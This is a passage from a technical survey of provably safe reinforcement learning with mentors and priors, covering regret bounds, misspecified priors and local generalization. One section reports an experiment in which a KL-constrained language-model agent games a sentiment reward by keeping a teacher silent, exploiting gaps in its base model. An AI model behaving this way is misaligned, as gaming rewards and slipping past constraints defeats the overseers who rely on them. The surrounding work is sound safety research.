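Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior. The agent's probabilities are then calibrated, so when it discards a hypothesis to which it assigns probability below η, the chance that this hypothesis is true is below η. The agent can discard at most N − 1 of the N hypotheses, so the chance that it ever discards the true one is at most η(N − 1).

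*More precise regret bound for DRL*, a 2018 post in which Kosoy first worked out the dependence on N, makes explicit that this is an average over the hypotheses, so one hypothesis could still carry most of the risk. The martingale argument behind the pessimistic agent rules this out. The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's probability starts at N here, and discarding false hypotheses only lowers it, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/η is at most ηN, whichever hypothesis is true.

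Since each hypothesis has a prior w of 1/N, this can be set beside Cohen and Hutter's bound:

$$\Pr[\text{truth discarded}] \le \frac{\eta}{w(\text{truth})}, \qquad \Pr[\text{agent first to cause } E] \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Both bounds divide a threshold for ignoring hypotheses by the prior mass of the hypothesis that keeps the agent safe. For the pessimistic agent, that hypothesis is the altered world $\mu_E$. Kosoy's agent doesn't need a false hypothesis, because the half of the true hypothesis that describes the advisor already identifies every trap. Its bound therefore doesn't include the constant $c_E$, but it requires the assumption that the advisor is sane.

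For both agents, lowering η makes discarding the true hypothesis less likely but also makes each delegation less informative. In the example with ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 gives at most a 10% chance of discarding the true hypothesis and so losing protection against traps. Reducing this bound to 1% requires η = 0.001, which raises the limit on expected delegations to about 60,600.

These numbers are manageable because N is only 10. The previous section supposed a true world that takes 20 bits to describe. A list of every 20-bit description has about a million entries, so keeping the chance of discarding the truth to 1% requires an η of about 10⁻⁸. The limit on delegations is then about 38 billion, which would take 1,200 years to answer at one request per second. The agent may need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

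### The regret bound

With regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over the N hypotheses, Kosoy bounds it by

$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\bar{t}}{T}+\sqrt{z}+\frac{z}{\eta}\Big(|\mathcal{A}|+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right),$$

where z stands for T(1 − γ) ln N divided by η, |𝒜| is the number of actions and C is a constant that the proof does not calculate. The quantity t̄ measures what a recoverable mistake can cost. Roughly speaking, t̄ = 9 means that no such mistake loses more than about nine steps' worth of full reward. It is smaller in worlds where the effects of past actions wear off quickly.

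The term ηN accounts for the loss from possibly discarding the true hypothesis. The term t̄/T arises because the agent may end each stretch in a worse position than the optimal policy would have, and longer stretches mean fewer such losses. The square-root term accounts for the loss from following the best policy for a wrong hypothesis. This loss shrinks because such a policy can earn less than the right one only if the rewards differ between hypotheses, and the agent learns from that difference. The last term accounts for the loss from delegating, since the advisor may choose poorly.

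The designer picks η and T to balance these costs. As γ approaches 1, η should fall in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T should grow in proportion to its reciprocal. The designer therefore has to fix the discount factor in advance. With these choices, the regret under *every* hypothesis is at most

$$C\left(N^6 \ln N\,\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\Big)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

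Four of the six powers of N come from converting a bound on average regret into a bound for each hypothesis. If the average regret over the N hypotheses is at most r, the regret under a single hypothesis could be as high as Nr, and moving that N inside the fourth root makes it N⁴.

With N = 10, ε = 0.1, four actions, t̄ = 9, and C = 1 as a placeholder, the large bracket is 10⁶ × 2.303 × 14 × 10, or about 322 million, and its fourth root is about 134. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if (1 − γ)^(1/4) is below 1/134. This requires an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of more than 322 million steps, or about ten years at one decision per second. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires a horizon ten thousand times longer.

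The average bound is ten times smaller and becomes informative after about 32,000 steps, or nine hours. Anyone who trusts the prior as a description of how often each hypothesis is true can use this figure. Longer lists soon make both horizons much longer:

| Number of hypotheses N | Horizon at which the average bound becomes informative | Horizon at which the bound for every hypothesis does |
|---|---|---|
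| 10 | 32,000 steps | 322 million steps |
| 100 | 6.4 million steps | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ steps |
| 1,000 | 970 million steps | 9.7 × 10²⁰ steps |

A true value of C above 1 would lengthen every horizon in the table in proportion to C⁴. These horizons concern how well the agent performs, whereas protection against traps begins at the first step and depends only on η and N. A designer who cared only about avoiding traps could therefore choose a very small η and accept the extra delegations.

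### What the finite state space does

Plaut and colleagues object that with finitely many states an agent can eventually query the mentor in every one, whereas in the real world the same state never comes up twice. They also describe Kosoy's bound as growing linearly with the number of states. That number does not appear in the theorem, where the bound depends on N and t̄. Kosoy's agent also does not have to ask in every state, because each hypothesis covers all of them, and an observation that refutes a hypothesis in one state refutes it everywhere. A larger state space matters indirectly, since a list of hypotheses that is likely to contain the truth will usually have to be longer.

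The original version of the result, in Kosoy's (2017) *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, excludes only states that the agent cannot reach from the starting state. The agent can reach both Heaven and Hell from there, so neither is excluded. A commenter, Michael Cohen, had suspected that the result applied only where the agent can get from any state to any other, which would exclude traps.

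Finiteness is essential for another reason. The 2017 post predicts that the theory will extend well beyond finite Markov decision processes but not to arbitrary environments, and an example shows what goes wrong. An agent can take action a, b or c, and receives no reward until it first takes c. If it does so at step τ, it receives rewards from then until step 2τ, and never again. The reward is proportional to the share of a's among its earlier actions in one world, and to the share of b's in the other.

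A single wrong choice between a and b loses only about one step's reward, so an advisor who flips a coin between a and b, and takes c at the right time, never does anything that looks like entering a trap. The advisor behaves identically in both worlds, and the agent's observations are also identical until it takes c, by which time its reward is already determined. In at least one of the worlds, these small losses add up to a catastrophe, and the agent loses about half of what it could have earned. No finite set of states can represent this environment, because describing it requires a running count of a's and b's, which can grow without limit.

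### Weaker advisors and longer lists

Kosoy's posts had already gone beyond the setting of the 2019 paper in several ways. In the earliest setting, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor knew both the environment and the reward, while the agent knew neither. Kosoy explains that the result there required the advisor's most likely action to always be the optimal one. Kosoy later required only that the advisor be sane, but in exchange let the agent see its rewards.

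The 2017 result also allows for corrupt states, in which neither the advisor's judgement nor the reward signal is reliable. An example might be a state in which the advisor has been deceived or threatened. The advisor must be sane only in uncorrupted states, but must never take an action there that leads to a corrupt one. The same post extends the result to countably infinite sets of hypotheses. Regret then goes to zero as γ approaches 1, whichever hypothesis is true, but no single rate holds for all of them. For example, the agent might consider only the first ten hypotheses at short horizons and the first thousand at much longer ones. If hypothesis 1,000 is true, the guarantee is empty until the horizon is long enough for the agent to consider it.

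A more serious difficulty is that a sane advisor may not exist in a world that is already dangerous. Suppose gas is leaking near the furnace and could ignite at any moment. Every second of delay lowers the chance of a good long-run outcome, so an operator who hesitates loses long-term value and is not sane. *Catastrophe mitigation using DRL*, another of the 2017 posts, deals with this by dividing the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. The advisor must still be sane in safe states, but in dangerous states it may lose long-term value at a rate of about δ per step.

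The post gives an example in which the agent averts a catastrophe that the advisor almost certainly would not. The task is to write a plan n binary digits long, and only one plan removes the danger. At each step of writing or erasing, catastrophe occurs with probability δ, which is of order n⁻⁵. The advisor can recognise the right plan and nearly always erases a completed wrong one, but it writes at random. For n = 30 there are about a billion possible plans and δ is about one in 24 million, so catastrophe would almost certainly occur before the advisor found the right plan. The agent's probability of catastrophe is of order n^(−1/4).

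That rate is slow. With a constant of 1, it falls below 10% only when n reaches 10,000. The agent's advantage over the advisor comes from the prior. The number of hypotheses N stays fixed as n grows, and under each hypothesis one plan is right. The agent therefore has only N candidates to write out and submit for approval, while the advisor searches among 2ⁿ plans. If none of the N were right, the advisor's ability to recognise a good plan would not help, because the agent would have no reason to write the right plan.

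## Is the true world in the prior?

Kosoy's plan-writing agent needs a true hypothesis on its list, which is a common requirement. Plaut and colleagues write that the Bayesian approach has two "tricky requirements". The prior must contain the true world model or an approximation to it, and the agent must be able to compute the posterior, at least approximately. They add that a finite list of possible worlds meets both requirements but is unrealistic in many applications. Statisticians call the assumption that the truth is on the list realizability, and its failure misspecification. Cohen and Hutter's theorem also requires the altered copies of the true world to have enough prior mass.

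### A valve that breaks on its 1,001st use

A furnace has a relief valve whose seal wears out. The valve works 1,000 times and breaks on the next use, which destroys the furnace and ends all reward. The controller is a pessimistic agent with β = 0.99, but its list contains only worlds whose rules never change, so an old valve behaves like a new one. The list has three worlds, each with a prior of one third, in which the valve's probability of breaking on each use is 0, 1% or 10%. The mentor operates the valve until the agent is willing to.

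| Safe uses so far | Posterior of "never breaks" | Posterior of "1% per use" | Posterior of "10% per use" | Worlds on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | all three |
| 100 | 73.2% | 26.8% | 0.002% | "never" and "1%" |
| 458 | 99.01% | 0.99% | almost 0 | "never" only |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.004% | almost 0 | "never" only |

After 458 safe uses, the shortlist contains only one world, in which the valve never breaks. Just before the 1,001st use, the agent's overall estimate of the risk is about one in 2.3 million and its worst-case estimate is zero, but the real risk is 100%.

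Nothing could have warned the agent that the list was wrong before the valve broke. Statisticians often test a model by comparing its predictions with the data, but the leading model had given a probability of 1 to everything that happened, and no model can fit better than that. Disagreement among plausible models is another common warning sign, but by this stage only one model was left.

A more pessimistic agent might avoid the disaster, but only by luck. With β = 0.999999, the 1% world stays on the shortlist until the valve has had 1,375 safe uses, and a 1% risk of disaster may be enough to keep the agent away from it. If the seal lasted for 1,500 uses instead, the agent would be as exposed as before.

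The example does not contradict Cohen and Hutter's theorem, because their list must also contain an altered copy of each world for every event that a program can recognise within the resource limit. The true world here is such a copy of the world in which the valve never breaks, changed so that the 1,001st use ends all reward. A list that met the theorem's conditions would therefore have included the true world.

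### Longer lists and their price

The obvious repair is to add to the prior some worlds whose rules change. Suppose the agent gives prior probability 1/2 to "the valve never breaks" and 1/(2k(k + 1)) to "the valve breaks on use k", for every k from 1 upwards, so that the probabilities add up to 1. After n safe uses, the posterior probability of "never breaks" is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the most probable alternative is always that the valve will break on the next use.

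With β = 0.999, this alternative leaves the shortlist after 999 safe uses. The agent then takes over from the mentor, operates the valve safely once, and breaks it on the next use. With β = 0.9991, the alternative stays on the shortlist until 1,110 safe uses, so the agent is still avoiding the valve when the 1,001st use is due. But it has also avoided the valve, for the same reason, on each of the 1,000 occasions when using it was safe. Whether the furnace survives now depends on the mentor, who may or may not know how long such seals last.

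Cohen and Hutter suggest a much longer list, which contains every semicomputable world. These are roughly the worlds whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. They argue that this list is long enough to make the assumption of realizability "innocuous". They acknowledge that nobody can compute the posterior over it, but hope that tractable approximations will preserve the safety results in practice, and perhaps in theory.

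Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) defend realizability in a similar way in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their hypotheses are causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code. By the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, so they conclude that their language can express every known scientific model.

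This is a good reply to the objection that the true world is missing from the list, but it helps much less with the bounds. If a world's prior probability halves with each bit of its description, even the one-kilobyte world described earlier has far too little prior mass for a practical β.

The description length also depends on the choice of programming language, which is arbitrary. A language with decimal numerals makes "breaks on use 1,000" simpler than "breaks on use 1,024", and a language with binary numerals does the opposite. For any two general-purpose languages, a fixed-length translator can convert programs from one to the other, so the priors they define differ by at most a constant factor. For an agent that only predicts, this factor is fairly harmless because it adds a limited amount to the total prediction error.

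Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts has no such protection from a bad prior. They construct languages in which the simplest worlds give zero reward forever after any departure from a chosen policy. A prior based on such a language can keep an agent on a bad policy, because an agent that never departs from the policy never sees evidence that the penalty isn't real.

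The hypotheses that stop this agent from exploring are of the same kind as the altered worlds that restrain the pessimistic agent. An agent will try nothing new if its language makes imaginary disasters very simple to describe, and it will not be cautious enough about a real danger that the language makes cumbersome to describe. If translating a description into another language makes it 100 bits longer, 1 − β must be about 10³⁰ times smaller to give the same protection.

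The best reply is that Leike and Hutter's languages are contrived, and that a designer would choose an ordinary one. Two ordinary languages may well disagree by only a modest number of bits about most events. But this is hard to check for the events that matter most, because they include catastrophes nobody has thought of, and covering those is the theorem's main attraction. Bengio and colleagues ask for a "neutral" prior and exclude priors engineered to cause harm from their results, but Leike and Hutter's examples make it hard to say what "neutral" means.

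### An agent smaller than its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that a realistic agent cannot have the true world among its hypotheses. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game and can hold in his head every game he might be playing, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it. Theoretical guarantees that assume such a model then fail, and so does the standard picture of learning, in which the agent starts with many hypotheses and rules out those that conflict with the evidence.

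More computing power does not solve this problem if the world may contain other agents with the same power. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI maximizes expected reward over all computable worlds, but no computer can run AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a world containing another AIXI agent is therefore not on AIXI's list, so analyses that assume it is do not apply. The pessimistic agent has a similar problem, because choosing its actions takes more computation than any world on its list contains. If pessimistic agents controlled two neighbouring furnaces, neither agent's list would include a true model of its surroundings.

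A world model in this theory only has to give the probabilities of the agent's next observation and reward, not describe the universe. A model of a furnace can ignore the individual gas molecules and treat their effect on the thermometer as random noise. Emmy may have room for that model, even though she has no room for one that tracks every molecule.

How good must such a simplified model be? The martingale argument from the pessimistic agent's proof gives an answer. Suppose the list contains a model ν that never gives any sequence of observations less than e⁻ᶜ times its true probability, for some number c. Then ν can stand in for the true world, and the bound on the probability of failure becomes

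$$\Pr[\text{agent first to cause } E] \;\le\; \frac{(1-\beta)\,e^{c}}{w(\nu_E)},$$

where $\nu_E$ is the altered copy of ν. An approximate model therefore works like a true one whose prior is smaller by a factor of eᶜ.

However, c measures the model's error over the agent's whole life. If the model's log loss exceeds the true world's by 0.001 nats on every step, c reaches 10 after 10,000 steps, and the bound is 22,000 times weaker. After a million steps, c is 1,000, and the bound is vacuous. A model that is approximately right on each step gives lasting protection only if its errors shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

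### What Bayes' rule does when no model is true

That bound allows for the worst case, and the simplified model's posterior may stay much higher. It falls only if another model on the list predicts the observations better, so the outcome depends on which false model predicts them best.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* remarks that, for independent observations from a fixed source, if the truth is not on the list, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the lowest relative entropy to the truth. Relative entropy is the average number of nats per observation by which the truth outpredicts a theory. The result holds for a finite list but needs further conditions for an infinite one, since Grünwald and Langford (2007) constructed a classification problem in which Bayesian predictions stay worse than those of the best theory on the list, however much data arrives.

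Even when the remark holds, the closest theory may be dangerous. Suppose that a furnace has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding on each use. Theory A puts the chance at one in a billion but predicts the ordinary sensor readings perfectly. Theory B has the right chance of an explosion but predicts the readings slightly worse, by 0.001 nats per observation. A loses only about 0.000006 nats per observation from its error about explosions. After 10,000 observations, the odds will typically have moved towards A by a factor of about 20,000. Relative entropy weights each error by how often the event occurs, so a thousandfold error about a rare catastrophe adds very little to it.

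This limits the usefulness of Cohen and Hutter's suggestion that the mentor act alone for a while before the agent starts, to raise the posterior of the true world. If the true world is not on the list, the mentor's data can push the posterior towards a false model. In the valve example, 458 uses by the mentor were enough to remove every dangerous world from the shortlist. A careful mentor makes things worse in one way, because data from a mentor who never has an accident contain no evidence against a theory like A.

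Bayes' rule can also give bad results in much more ordinary problems. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) fits standard linear models to simulated data. The models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, but in the data it varies. As the sample grows, the posterior shifts towards worse models with ever more variables. The proposed repair raises the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below 1, called the learning rate, so that each observation changes the agent's beliefs less. The paper's SafeBayes method chooses this power from the data.

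A learning rate of 0.1 would make the valve controller ten times slower to gain confidence. The 1% world would stay on its shortlist for about 4,580 safe uses, well past the break. But nothing in the data justifies such a low rate, because the model in which the valve never breaks has predicted perfectly. Methods like SafeBayes can correct a misspecification that already shows in the data, but the wear in the seal does not show there before the valve breaks.

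### Hypotheses that leave something open

The pessimistic agent considers many worlds, but each of them must include a probability for everything. Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing an alternative called infra-Bayesianism since 2020. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis might be that the valve works for the first 500 uses, after which anything may happen. This hypothesis is true of the real valve, although it leaves the 1,001st use open. An agent that relied on it would stop, or call for a new valve, after 500 uses.

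Realizability then becomes a much weaker assumption, because the list only has to contain a set that includes the true distribution, rather than an exact description of the world. This also helps Emmy, who may be able to store a true partial description of a world too big for her to model completely.

The guarantee becomes weaker too. The agent can expect to do about as well as the best policy does in the worst case the true hypothesis allows. The hypothesis "anything may happen" is always true, but its worst case is so bad that the guarantee is empty. The designer still has to supply hypotheses that are true and specific enough to be useful. For example, somebody has to know that valves are reliable for 500 uses but perhaps not for 5,000.

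Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove regret bounds for this approach in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In each round, the agent makes a decision, and an adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. The bounds show which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and they cover versions of two standard problems, linear bandits and reinforcement learning with finitely many states. The paper does not deal with computational efficiency. Because regret is summed over rounds, the bounds allow any single loss. Extending them to environments with traps would require an additional argument, perhaps one involving a mentor.

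### Bounding harm with a posterior

Other researchers have kept ordinary Bayesian hypotheses and used the posterior as a guardrail that blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The bound described earlier from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* divides by the true theory's prior, and the paper warns that this can make it far larger than 1. A sharper version ranks the theories by posterior and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory is an upper bound on the real one.

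The paper tests this on a game with ten possible actions, each described by ten binary features. A hidden vector of ten binary digits determines the average reward for each action, so there are 1,024 theories, and the truth is always one of them. An episode lasts up to 25 steps but ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a certain threshold, so the high rewards the agent seeks are also dangerous.

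Over 10,000 episodes per setting, very low values of α blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. Values near 1 blocked few actions, and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the probability of harm over the posterior, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. Since every theory has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005. Overall, the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true probability of harm of 50%, estimates with a large α were usually too low.

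The true theory was among the candidates throughout the experiment, so the results show what the method gives up when its main premise holds. According to the paper, nobody knows how to compute such posteriors efficiently for realistic theories, how to find the most cautious plausible theory while the system is running, or how to correct for the errors of a neural network that estimates these quantities. The paper suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, so that no single theory has to model the whole world correctly.

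### The experiment with a language model

The best evidence about neural networks comes from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which examines a common method of training language models. Developers first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it earn more reward, while limiting how far it may move from the base model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (relative entropy). The idea is that a policy close to a model of humans will not do anything terrible that humans would not do.

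The flaw is that the base model only approximates the humans. If a human never takes some action and the base model gives it a probability of one in 22,000, an agent that always takes the action has a divergence of only about 10 nats from the base model but an infinite divergence from the human.

A good Bayesian imitator has to keep such probabilities above zero, because it cannot be sure what humans would do in a situation it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent can exploit this. Once any event E happens for the first time, there is a policy with near-maximal value, by the agent's estimate, whose divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe E, the reward function and a target value, plus a constant. The bound does not depend on the amount of training data.

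The proof again uses altered copies, this time of the models of human behaviour. For each such model, the imitator's list contains another that acts identically until E happens and then maximizes reward. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two, so the altered copies keep their share of the posterior. This kind of lasting uncertainty makes the pessimistic agent safer, because that agent plans for the worst case. Here the agent optimizes against a mixture of all the models, so the uncertainty lets it misbehave.

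More training data would help if it used up the simple events that have not yet happened, but it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They then ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second, smaller network scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers set a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and built the agent's network so that it could not exceed this limit. They ran the experiment three times with the larger budget and four times with the smaller, and discarded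 one of the four runs because the agent had learned to earn much less reward.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to keep the teacher silent. The student then stayed silent too, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget at the start to make silence likely. Continued silence then used very little, because the base model assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which increased its total reward by fitting more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it managed to keep the teacher silent only part of the time.

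GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent sent them more often.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent had moved further from human behaviour than one would expect from its budget.

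The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator. In the theorem, behaviour is simple because it earns a high reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The setting was narrow, with one role and one flawed reward, and the worst outcome was rudeness. The experiment does show that an optimizer can find and amplify simple behaviour to which its base model assigns very low probability.

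### What has followed

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average with a minimum. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a shortlist of models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model of the human is on the shortlist, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the human. The imitator needs less help over time, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite.

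Nobody knew how to approximate this imitator with a large neural network, and the paper reports no experiment with it. It mentions an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, as a possible step. But the authors are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis.

Ensembles are nevertheless the usual substitute in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data without acting. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes approximating a posterior with a finite ensemble as common practice, and measures uncertainty by how much the networks' average predictions disagree. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains ten models and plans with a pessimistic subset of five.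 In its reported learning curve, the agent's estimated return stayed below the true return, and spikes in uncertainty coincided with drops in the estimated value of the action.

These are encouraging signs for errors that show up as disagreement, but weak evidence about hypotheses with very little mass. An ensemble that gives equal weight to ten models cannot represent a probability between 0 and 10%. The altered world in the earlier 20-bit example had a prior of about one in a billion, so an equally weighted ensemble would need about a billion members to contain it once. Ten networks trained on 1,000 successful uses of a valve would probably agree that it works.

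Bengio and some of his co-authors have taken a different direction, which they call Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that ordinary training lets a network settle arbitrarily on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. If one of two such explanations predicts that an action is harmful, the system should report a substantial risk instead of choosing between them. The 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describes a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, with a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predicted risk is too high. The training must not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

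The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that would be dangerous even behind its guardrail. It groups the possible predictors by how well they score in training. The chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. For illustration, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The paper argues that both the share and the factor should be small but does not measure them. It also specifies what the system that prepares the training data must achieve, without giving a finished algorithm.

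Bengio and colleagues use "dangerous" to mean dangerous according to the posterior, not the real world. They leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to recognise the relevant hazards, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes due to missing data. If the list of possible worlds for a furnace includes none in which the valve wears, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would put the risk of the valve's 1,001st use at one in 2.3 million, and the guardrail would allow it.

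## Local generalization: relying on advice given in similar situations

The valve controller failed because its list of possible worlds did not include the true one. The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues uses no such list. It relies on what its mentor did in similar situations, and asks the mentor when no earlier situation is similar enough. It never estimates how dangerous an action is. Plaut and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024 for an agent whose only task is to survive, and extended it in 2025 to agents that must also earn reward.

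### Advice that carries over

A situation x is a list of n numbers, such as a furnace's temperature and pressure, and the distance between two situations is the straight-line distance between the lists. As before, the payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x on step t. Write $\pi^m(x)$ for the action the mentor would take in x. Local generalization is the assumption that, for some number L, all situations x and x′ and every step t satisfy

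$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Both terms on the left are chances of survival in the same situation, x. The first is the chance if the agent does what the mentor would do in x, and the second is the chance if it does what the mentor would do in x′. Suppose L is 0.001 per degree and the operator holds the fuel steady at 900 degrees. Then, at 903 degrees, holding it steady gives a chance of survival at most 0.003 lower than doing what the operator would do there.

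Lipschitz continuity of the payoff compares the same action in two situations, and it neither implies local generalization nor follows from it. Suppose venting a furnace is safe and leaving it closed carries a 10% risk, at every temperature. The payoffs don't vary with temperature, so their Lipschitz constant is 0. But if the operator vents below 800 degrees and not above, then copying the operator's action from just above 800 degrees when the furnace is just below it adds a 10% risk. The two temperatures can be arbitrarily close, so no L satisfies local generalization. Conversely, an operator who always takes the same action satisfies local generalization with L = 0, however abruptly the risk of that action changes between situations.

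The first of these cases can arise only if the mentor does not always pick the safest action. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor always does, a payoff with Lipschitz constant L satisfies local generalization with constant 2L. The payoff of the mentor's action in x′ changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′ when that action is used in x instead. In x′, it is at least as safe as the action the mentor would take in x, and that action's payoff also differs between the two situations by at most L times the distance. Using the mentor's action from x′ in x therefore gives a payoff at most 2L times the distance below that of the mentor's own action in x.

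In effect, the inequality requires the two actions to be about equally safe wherever the mentor switches from one to the other. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the example of an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the inequality might fail when spots are encoded by size alone, but a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent needs only the distance from its present situation to the nearest of certain earlier ones, not L or the encoding itself. But those distances must come from an encoding in which the inequality is true. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. It is also unclear whether real risks change gradually enough for the inequality to hold in any convenient encoding.

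### Why smooth risk is not enough

In 2024 Plaut and colleagues proved that gradual risk and a perfect mentor do not by themselves let an agent avoid catastrophe with few queries. In their construction, each situation is a random point between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. An adversary cuts the line into f equal sections and decides independently for each section which action is right. The right action is perfectly safe. The wrong one has a payoff of

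$$\mu(x,\text{wrong}) \;=\; 1 - L\left(\frac{1}{2f} - |x-m|\right),$$

where m is the midpoint of the section. Its risk is L/(2f) at the midpoint and falls to zero at the edges, so the right answer can change from one section to the next without any jump in risk. The risk of each action never changes faster than L, and the mentor, who knows all the right answers, is certain to survive.

A query in one section gives no information about any other. The agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked, and because it never sees payoffs, it does not find out whether it guessed right.

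Suppose the agent has a million steps and 1,000 queries, and L = 1. The adversary uses about 31,600 sections, the geometric mean of the number of steps and the number of queries. The queries reach at most about 3% of the sections, so the agent is wrong on about 484,000 steps. An average error carries a 1 in 126,000 chance of catastrophe, but together the errors leave the agent only about a 2% chance of survival. With 100 million steps and 10,000 queries, its chance of survival is about four in a million.

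The adversary can use neither too many sections nor too few. With a million sections, each error would carry at most a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe, and the agent would have at least a 61% chance of survival even if it were wrong every time. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. The proof uses a number of sections between the number of queries and the number of steps, and shows that worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows for any agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

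### Which mentors an agent can learn from

In the construction, the mentor may switch actions thousands of times along the line, and the possible number of switches grows with T. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy and is not too rich. They use two standard measures of richness, both for policies with two actions.

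The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible assignment of actions. Policies of the form "close the valve above a certain pressure" have VC dimension 1, because at any single pressure some policy closes the valve and another leaves it open, but no policy closes it at one pressure and leaves it open at a higher one. The class of mentors in the construction has VC dimension f.

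The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner by choosing each situation in response to the learner's earlier guesses, while some policy in the class remains right every time. It is infinite for thresholds, because the adversary can present the pressure in the middle of the range where the answer is still open, declare the guess wrong, and repeat this in the remaining half forever. This requires unlimited precision. A 16-bit sensor has only 65,536 readings, so halving the range can force only 16 mistakes.

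A class of infinite Littlestone dimension can still be learnable if the adversary cannot choose situations so precisely. With smoothed inputs, the adversary picks a probability distribution for the next situation, and no set of situations may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution. If σ = 0.01, a range with a baseline probability of one in ten thousand can have a probability of at most 1% under the adversary's distribution. The adversary soon has trouble producing situations in the range where the learner could still make mistakes.

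The guarantee of avoiding catastrophe requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with smoothed inputs. Another construction in the 2024 paper shows that these conditions are not enough without local generalization. The mentor takes action 1 in one secret section of the line and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. Such policies have a VC dimension of at most 2, and the situations are uniformly random. With 31,600 sections, 1,000 queries have only about a 3% chance of finding the secret one, but over a million steps the agent will land in it about 32 times. The agent almost certainly dies unless it has found the section.

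### The algorithm

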